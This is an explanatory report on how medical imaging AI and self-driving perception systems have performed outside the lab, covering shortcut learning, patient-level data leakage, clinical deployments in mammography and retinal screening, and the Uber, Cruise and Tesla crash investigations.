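In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024), Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues scrambled data from 13 datasets, including X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and doctors' notes. For an X-ray, they shuffled all the pixels at random, which destroys every shape and leaves only the mix of light and dark, from which no doctor could diagnose anything. Models trained on shuffled data still averaged an AUC of 0.73 on shuffled test data from the same source. They averaged only 0.52 on shuffled data from other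 institutions, so almost nothing they had learned carried over.

Ong Ly and colleagues use the shuffled score to predict how a normal model will do elsewhere:

predicted external AUC = internal AUC − (shuffled AUC − 0.5)

For one COVID-19 collection, the internal AUC was 0.99 and the shuffled AUC was 0.80, so the formula predicted an external AUC of 0.69. The model scored 0.64 on patients from the researchers' own hospital. Averaged over all the datasets, the internal AUC was 0.87, the predicted external AUC 0.64 and the actual external AUC 0.68. The formula can be far off for individual datasets. It predicted 0.52 for heart tracings, where the model scored 0.70, and for one large X-ray collection the ordinary internal score was closer to the external result than the prediction was. A high shuffled AUC is therefore a good reason to distrust a dataset, but the formula cannot replace testing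 at another hospital.

### How often accuracy falls

Researchers chose many of these cases because they expected a failure. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) gives a fairer picture because it includes every study the team could find from 2015 to early 2021 that reported both internal and external results. It covers 83 studies of 86 algorithms.

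| Change on external data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Any decrease | 70 (81%) |
| Decrease of at least 0.05 | 42 (49%) |
| Decrease of at least 0.10 | 21 (24%) |

The decreases are on a scale from 0 to 1. If changing hospitals made no difference, about half of the algorithms should have improved by chance, so the loss is real and common. But about half lost less than 0.05 or nothing, and losses as large as those of the COVID-19 models are unusual. Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies that predicted which algorithms would lose more, so a team can't tell from a study's design whether its model will be in the worst quarter.

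These 86 algorithms are also a selected group, because their developers had obtained outside data and published the result, which many teams never did. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest images. Of 319 relevant papers, only 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review, and the reviewers judged none of those models fit for clinical use.

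Forty-seven of the 61 papers reported only internal tests. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of those accidentally used a public dataset that contained the model's training images. This mistake is easy to make because people had merged public datasets and released them again under new names. Sixteen papers took their comparison images from a set of pneumonia patients aged one to five, so a model could do well on this data by telling adults from small children.

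Newer reviews suggest a smaller loss, but most of them compare different models. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022) reports a combined AUC of 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones, with the share of cancers found falling from 89% to 83%. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026), a review of programs that detect macular degeneration, an eye disease, found no significant difference between studies with and without external validation. Teams may be more likely to test a model elsewhere if they expect it to perform well there, which would hide a loss. Measuring the loss requires internal and external results for the same model, and these remain scarce in some fields. Of 13 studies of three-dimensional breast imaging in *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), one reported both.

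Some models perform about as well on images from elsewhere as on their own test sets. *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* (2026) describes a program that sorts images of the larynx into low and high risk. Its AUC was 0.89 on its own test set, 0.85 on images from Greece and 0.88 on those from Spain, and neither drop was statistically significant.

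### The same patient in training and test

A score can also mislead without any change of hospital. In *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect 15 conditions in photographs of the back of the eye. The dataset had 20,351 photographs from public collections and Russian clinics. On the internal test, the AUC was between 0.95 and 0.997 for every condition. The team then tried the network on 68 cases from an institution that had also supplied training images, and it was right in 44 (64.7%).

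AUC measures how well the network ranks images for one condition at a time, while accuracy measures how often its final answer is right across all 15, so the gap between these two figures can't be read as a 30-point loss. The results for healthy eyes can be compared directly. The network correctly passed 93% of them on the internal test and 57% (20 of 35) at the clinic. It found all six cases of glaucoma and diabetic eye damage there, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

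The best-documented cause is patient-level data leakage, in which images of the same patient appear in both the training set and the test set. Vasilev and colleagues assigned retinal photographs at random, with 70% going to training. If a patient has two photographs and one is in the test set, there is a 70% chance that the other is in the training set. If a patient has three, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. The pattern of blood vessels in the retina is unique to each person and changes little over time, so a network can recognise the patient and repeat the diagnosis from the training data.

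Overlap between the training and test sets can hide a very weak model. Suppose 80% of test images have a counterpart in the training set, and the network gets all of those right from memory but only 65% right for new patients. Its measured accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 93%.

The team had no patient identifiers that covered the whole collection, so they used blood vessel patterns to group photographs that seemed to come from the same person. They then kept each group on one side of the train-test split and trained new models. Average AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.934. The F1 score averaged over the conditions, which drops with false alarms and missed cases, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. Even these figures may be too high, because the method misses some matches, for instance when a cataract hides the vessels.

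AUC changed so little because it can stay high despite many false positives when a condition is rare. If 20 of 4,000 images show the condition and the network ranks 50 other images above all of them, the AUC is still 0.99. But the network has to flag 70 images to catch all 20 cases, which gives an F1 score of 0.44. In the regrouped test, the F1 scores for signs of high blood pressure, hardened arteries and lupus were between 0.32 and 0.42.

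Vasilev and colleagues suggest three further causes, including a different mix of patients. Half of the clinic's patients had healthy eyes, compared with a fifth of the internal test set, and they estimate that this difference lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points. Their results don't support this. On the internal test, the network was right about 93% to 94% of the time both for healthy eyes and for each condition seen at the clinic, so a different mix of the same kinds of patient should have left accuracy at about 94%. They also mention unfamiliar cameras, but state elsewhere that the clinic used the same devices as in the training data.

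Their remaining suggestion is shortcut learning. The AUC of 0.997 for cataract may partly reflect blur. A clouded lens blurs the photograph, so the model could classify a badly focused picture of a healthy eye as a cataract. The clinic test had only 68 cases, three of them cataracts, which is too few to show how much this or any other cause contributed.

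## What happened when medical imaging systems were used with patients?

A model can stay accurate at a new hospital and still do little for patients. Its benefit also depends heavily on how common the disease is, the alarm threshold, and what staff do with the result. American clinics began adopting software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and a later study of more than 600,000 examinations found no benefit. Google's program for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken in Thai clinics, but it did well in India, where it has screened more than 600,000 patients. In a Swedish randomised trial, radiologists using newer mammography software found more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings.

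### How often is an alarm right?

A program's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged. A patient with a positive result needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alarms that are right. It also depends on prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

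The table applies the formula to 10,000 people and the earlier example of a pneumonia detector, which had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

At 1% prevalence, the share of alarms that are correct depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only from 8% to 9%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 48%.

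The AUC shows none of this. It compares one diseased case with one healthy one at a time, so prevalence doesn't affect it. It also combines results across all thresholds, while a clinic has to choose one.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2016 results of Google's retinal program on photographs from American patients at two thresholds. The program had 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity at the first threshold, and 97.5% and 93.4% at the second. Among 10,000 people of whom 5% have the disease, the first threshold would miss about 49 cases and raise about 180 false alarms, while the second would miss about 13 and raise about 630. The network and its AUC are the same at both thresholds. Whether finding 36 more cases is worth 450 more unnecessary referrals depends on how many patients the eye clinics can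 see and how much harm a missed case does.

### The first mammography software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer, and a radiologist decides whether each one needs follow-up. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the software in 1998. Its early support came from laboratory studies of how many cancers it marked on selected mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

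The first results from clinics were also encouraging. In 2001 Freer and Ulissey reported that the software increased the number of cancers found among 12,860 women by 19.5%, while the share of women recalled for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. *Screening mammograms* (2006) reported a gain of 7.6% at the Mayo Clinic, where radiologists found 105 cancers unaided in 21,349 mammograms and eight more after seeing the software's marks.

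In studies of this kind, the radiologist records a reading without the software, then immediately looks again with the software's marks on screen. Any cancer noticed only at the second look counts as a gain. But the design can hardly detect a loss, which could occur, for example, if radiologists in everyday work search less carefully because they expect the software to catch what they miss.

In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) software on less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at more than $400 million a year.

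For a while, studies of ordinary practice produced conflicting results. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, a 2008 news report, compares two of them. Gromet's group found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, had found that CAD did not improve accuracy at the sites using it.

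Fenton's team followed 43 mammography facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software during that time. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth, while the number of cancers found stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms. But only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain in sensitivity. The radiologists were also new to the software and mostly reading film.

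Lehman and colleagues addressed these objections by comparing 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The mammograms came from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009, and the researchers linked them to cancer registries.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |

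Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The study was also not randomized, so the women whose mammograms were read with CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Even so, a study of this size would very likely have detected a benefit near 19.5%.

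CAD's results were disappointing largely because few of the women screened have cancer. If CAD increased the number of cancers found by a fifth, it would find about one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. Lehman and colleagues calculate that it would also place between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on those women's images. The radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss all the others.

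Radiologists may also take the absence of a mark as reassurance. Patient Care Online describes an experiment in which they read the same kind of cases with and without CAD. The software hardly helped with visible masses it had marked, where they found 83.1% of the cancers with it and 82.7% without. For masses it had left unmarked, they found fewer cancers with it (30.1%) than without (37.4%).

A randomised British trial had more favourable results. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concludes that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two radiologists without it. This is hard to reconcile with the American data, because software that doesn't improve one reader's performance should not be able to replace a second reader. Radiologists in a trial may pay more attention to the software's marks than they would in everyday work.

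### Google's retinopathy program in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Early treatment usually prevents this, so many countries regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses took the photographs and sent them to a specialist elsewhere, and an answer could take ten weeks.

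Besides its 2016 results, Google's program had already done well on 25,326 images from Thailand's own screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports a sensitivity of 97% for disease that needed referral, compared with 74% for the human graders, and a specificity of 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. This was external validation on the right population, but it included only gradable images, meaning those clear enough to assess, so it could not show what would happen to images that were not.

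Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were trying out the program, which was supposed to give an answer within ten minutes. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article on the research, the program rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light.

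The study's rules required any patient whose photograph the program rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them. The program also ran on remote servers, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

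Studies usually leave rejected images out of both sensitivity and specificity, since a rejection is neither a right answer nor a wrong one. But if a clinic refers every patient whose image the program can't grade, a 20% rejection rate sends far more healthy people to a specialist than the 4% false positive rate that comes with 96% specificity.

During the study, Google changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic referring those patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some people an unnecessary trip, but it also returned some of the work to the specialists whose shortage was the reason for using the program.

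The program remained accurate in the same setting. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The program had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. Specificity was about 95% for both. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, whether for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. The problems in Thailand were therefore mainly with workflow, and a more accurate classifier would not have fixed the lighting or the internet connection.

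The largest record comes from India, where Brant and colleagues, most of them from Google, drew random samples from the program's use at 45 sites in Tamil Nadu between 2019 and 2023. Three American eye doctors graded each of the 4,537 photographs. For the two most severe stages of retinopathy, the program had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity. It rated four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so no patient with gradable severe disease went without one. The sample contained only 146 severe cases, so a true miss rate of about 2% is possible.

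Only about half of the alarms for severe disease (50.7%) were correct, because 3.7% of the patients had it. That is still a good result for a screening programme, because a flagged patient is about 14 times as likely as the average patient to have severe disease, and the next step is an eye examination, which does little harm.

The sensitivity and specificity may be somewhat inflated. Brant and colleagues kept only photographs on which all three doctors agreed, which probably removed some difficult ones, and calculated accuracy only for gradable photographs.

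The program still rejected about the same share of photographs as in Thailand, 20.9% of the Indian sample, while the doctors considered 13.1% ungradable. The doctors could therefore grade at least 37% of the images it rejected, which lends some support to the Thai nurses' complaint. Google had set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis. The program rejected 33% of photographs from patients over 60, compared with 15% from younger patients.

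The Indian clinics had better ways of dealing with a bad photograph. Staff took up to three of each eye, and if none was good enough, they used drops to widen the pupil and tried again. A rejected photograph still led to a referral, but at many sites an ophthalmologist was already involved. At the hospitals one examined every patient, and at the smaller vision centres one reviewed the cases by video link. Google has since licensed the program to three companies, which aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*.

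### A randomised trial in breast screening

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that each reader therefore views hundreds of mostly normal images a week, while radiologists are scarce. Newer software, built on neural networks, might do some of that reading.

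Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

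*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table adds the detection rate from an earlier analysis of the trial.

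| | AI-supported | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to test whether the rate was not much worse with AI, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just inside that limit. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), although these counts are small.

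Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if none of the extra ones would have caused harm. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. They may be cancers that radiologists caught one screening round early, which would help the patients, or slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

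Experts differ on whether the benefit is real. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, argues that it is, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. If radiologists are finding dangerous cancers earlier, the next screening round should turn up fewer of them in the AI group.

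Studies without random assignment found results in the same direction as MASAI's. The position paper cites one in which cancer detection rose by 17% while false positives fell by 32% and workload by 34%, and another in which detection rose by 18%. On their own, these results would call for the same caution as the American studies of CAD, because the groups may have differed in other ways.

Other programmes use the software as an extra reader instead of a replacement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the software's result. A case went to a joint discussion if the software's score passed a set limit, even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than two readers alone. It keeps the radiologists' first judgement independent of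 the software, but it adds work.

### Why did some systems succeed?

Image quality was a bigger problem for the retinal programs than for mammography, which uses dedicated machines and trained staff. Google's strict filter inconvenienced patients, but a looser one can let through images too poor to grade. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a different program, developed on photographs that experts took through widened pupils. Field workers with handheld cameras went from house to house in 20 regions of India and photographed 20,489 eyes without widening the pupils. The program accepted about a third of the ungradable images. It detected 63% of the eyes with disease that needed referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged had such disease.

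The consequences of a false alarm also differed. CAD placed several false marks on a typical woman's images, and a radiologist had to judge each one. In MASAI, a high score mainly led to a second reading, which the woman would have had anyway without AI. The Swedish radiologists also recalled women much less often. Their specificity was 98.5%, or about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women, compared with about 84 in the American data of Lehman and colleagues, although the two countries count a positive result somewhat differently.

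Thresholds need checking again whenever the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the new one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share given the top score stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of screen-detected cancers that only one radiologist would read falls from 13% to 6.5%. This update helped, but a clinic that kept its threshold and installed a worse version might not notice for years.

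Radiologists can still rely on the software too much. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experimenters had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would get wrong. In another small experiment, ten British screening readers looked at cancers that a real AI system had missed. Their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. This drop was larger than the one for masses that CAD had left unmarked.

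MASAI carried the same risk, because most examinations were read by only one radiologist, who knew that the score was low. If that had made the radiologists careless, the cancers they missed should have appeared later as interval cancers. The main outcome could therefore show harm as well as benefit, which early CAD studies could not do. Within the limits of its confidence interval, the trial found no such harm.

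A program can also work without a human reader. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, an autonomous retinopathy system had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity with no specialist checking its results on the spot. American regulators cleared it in 2018. Despite this evidence, approved systems of this kind were not widely used. Brant and colleagues found only 3,440 billing records for them between 2019 and 2023, in a database covering 107 million patients.

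Colonoscopy has provided more randomised evidence of benefit. Software that highlights possible growths on the live video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another. But when 19 experienced doctors in Poland worked without the software, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before it came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. Relying on the software may have weakened their skills, but the comparison was not randomised and covered only the three months before and after the software's introduction, so a change in patients could also explain the drop.

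Some of these studies measured outcomes closer to patients' health than others. The laboratory studies of CAD counted how many known cancers the software marked. The colonoscopy trials counted growths, and most of the extra growths found with the software were small. The trials did not follow patients to see whether fewer developed cancer. The Indian study showed that patients with severe retinopathy received a referral, but not how many attended or kept their sight. MASAI came closer by following women for up to two years after screening, though a difference in deaths from breast cancer would take much longer to appear.

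## How did driving perception fail on public roads?

In a clinic, a person usually looks at a program's output before anyone acts on it. A self-driving car's software steers and brakes by itself, so it must do more than recognise what is on the road. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres because its software had misjudged where the impact was. The US vehicle-safety regulator is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance software fails to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras' view.

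### From sensor data to steering and braking

Engineers commonly divide the work of a driving system into five stages:

- **Detection** finds objects in the data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
- **Classification** gives each object a label, such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian".
- **Tracking** links detections of the same object over time, which gives its speed and direction.
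- **Prediction** estimates where each object will go next.
- **Planning** chooses the car's own path and speed.

A standard detection benchmark covers only detection and classification. It consists of separate images on which people have drawn a labelled box around each car, cyclist or pedestrian. A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the human-drawn box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, often with a minimum of 0.5. The score summarises how many objects the detector finds and how many false alarms it raises.

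Because each image counts separately, the score doesn't show whether a detector gives the same person the same label from one moment to the next. A missed pedestrian also lowers the score by the same amount whether she is on the far pavement or directly in front of the car.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving equipment hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 45 mph and was going 39 mph when it hit her.

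The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's recordings to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
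| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

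To predict a path, Uber's software combined an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its category. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after most of the changes the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record several new positions, it predicted that she would move along the lane with the traffic, although she was walking across it.

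This rule made small labelling errors far more harmful than a benchmark score would suggest. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and labels a person correctly in 90% of them, with errors at random. The label changes each time an error appears and again when it goes away, so the software would erase the person's history almost twice a second.

Classifying the woman as a pedestrian might not have been enough either, because Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB also says the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Uber's cars had driven this 11-mile loop about 50,000 times, but those trips mostly tested the software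 on what usually happened there.

The late prediction left little time to brake. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. At 44 mph, the car needed about 41 metres to stop within those limits, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before it would reach the woman. The sensors had detected her more than three seconds before that point.

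By the time the software recognised the danger, avoiding a collision required harder braking than the software was allowed to apply. It classed this as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

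After that second, even maximum braking could not prevent the collision. When a collision was unavoidable, Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman.

The operator was meant to be the main safeguard, but she had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to keep operators attentive while the car drove itself.

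The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation shows that braking 1.4 seconds before impact could still have made a large difference, partly because a slower car would have given her time to get out of the way. It assumed perfect sensors, so it doesn't show that Volvo's system would have recognised her.

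After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes. This makes a wrong label less dangerous but doesn't reduce how often the software gets labels wrong. Uber also made the software brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. One of them hit a pedestrian on the evening of 2 October 2023. Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired, in a filing with a California regulator. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and much of the software detail is redacted in the public version, but the analysis gives a precise timeline.

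The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan beside it had just set off on a green light when a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. The Cruise software classified her as a pedestrian and predicted that she would clear its lane in time, which she did. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, just short of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, where the Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the first impact.

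Detection, classification and tracking had all worked until the Nissan hit the woman. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But when the software planned the car's route, it considered only whether either of them would get in the car's way, not what would happen if they hit each other.

Within a second of the first collision, the software was classifying and tracking the woman only intermittently. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when the car was about 6.5 metres from the point of impact. The software sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before impact because it had detected something in the road ahead. The car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

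Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if its software had commanded braking by the moment she landed. But it also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when braking could have avoided the collision. The conclusion makes sense only if the software would have needed most of those two seconds to recognise the danger.

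*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical. Koopman writes that the software could have treated several earlier events as warnings, including a pedestrian stopping in a traffic lane and another vehicle hitting her a few feet away. He adds that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, although California law tells drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way, but relying on that prediction left less room for error.

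A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent cites reaction times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for hazards that drivers expect, and longer times for unexpected ones at night. The Cruise software issued its command to brake about half a second after she landed, which was faster than a typical person would have reacted but too late to avoid hitting her.

The software then misidentified which part of the car had hit the woman, an error an attentive driver would not have made. Its response to a collision depended on which part of the car was hit, and it worked that out from the object's tracked position. At the moment of impact, the woman was so low and close that the car blocked the lidar's view of everything except her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

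The car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact like this one, whereas after a frontal impact with a pedestrian it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. It was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

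The car stopped after about 20 feet only because the woman's body was interfering with a wheel. This caused a mismatch in wheel speeds, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. One of the side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

Exponent found that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the dragging. The collision software treated everything except a vehicle or other large object as a possible person, so it would have responded the same way whatever the label. But it had her position wrong. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again, since it had recently lost track of a pedestrian who was hit. The staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

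Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the fault could occur when a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, and the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The recall covered only behaviour after a collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, was separately looking into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians in the road. NHTSA cited two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

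### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

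A program that recognises bad input can do less about it in a moving car than in a clinic. When Google's retinal program rejected a photograph, a nurse could take another. A car can only slow down or hand over to the driver, and a handover takes time. At 65 mph, a driver who takes two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard travels 58 to 87 metres first.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the investigation's first stage, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar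 conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that officials were examining six additional crashes for a possible link.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It also expanded the investigation from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million (NHTSA, 2026, opening summary). The agency has raised concerns but has not concluded that the software is defective.

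Tesla says it has improved the system. It began developing an update to the degradation detection in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed, so it probably would not have changed the other six.

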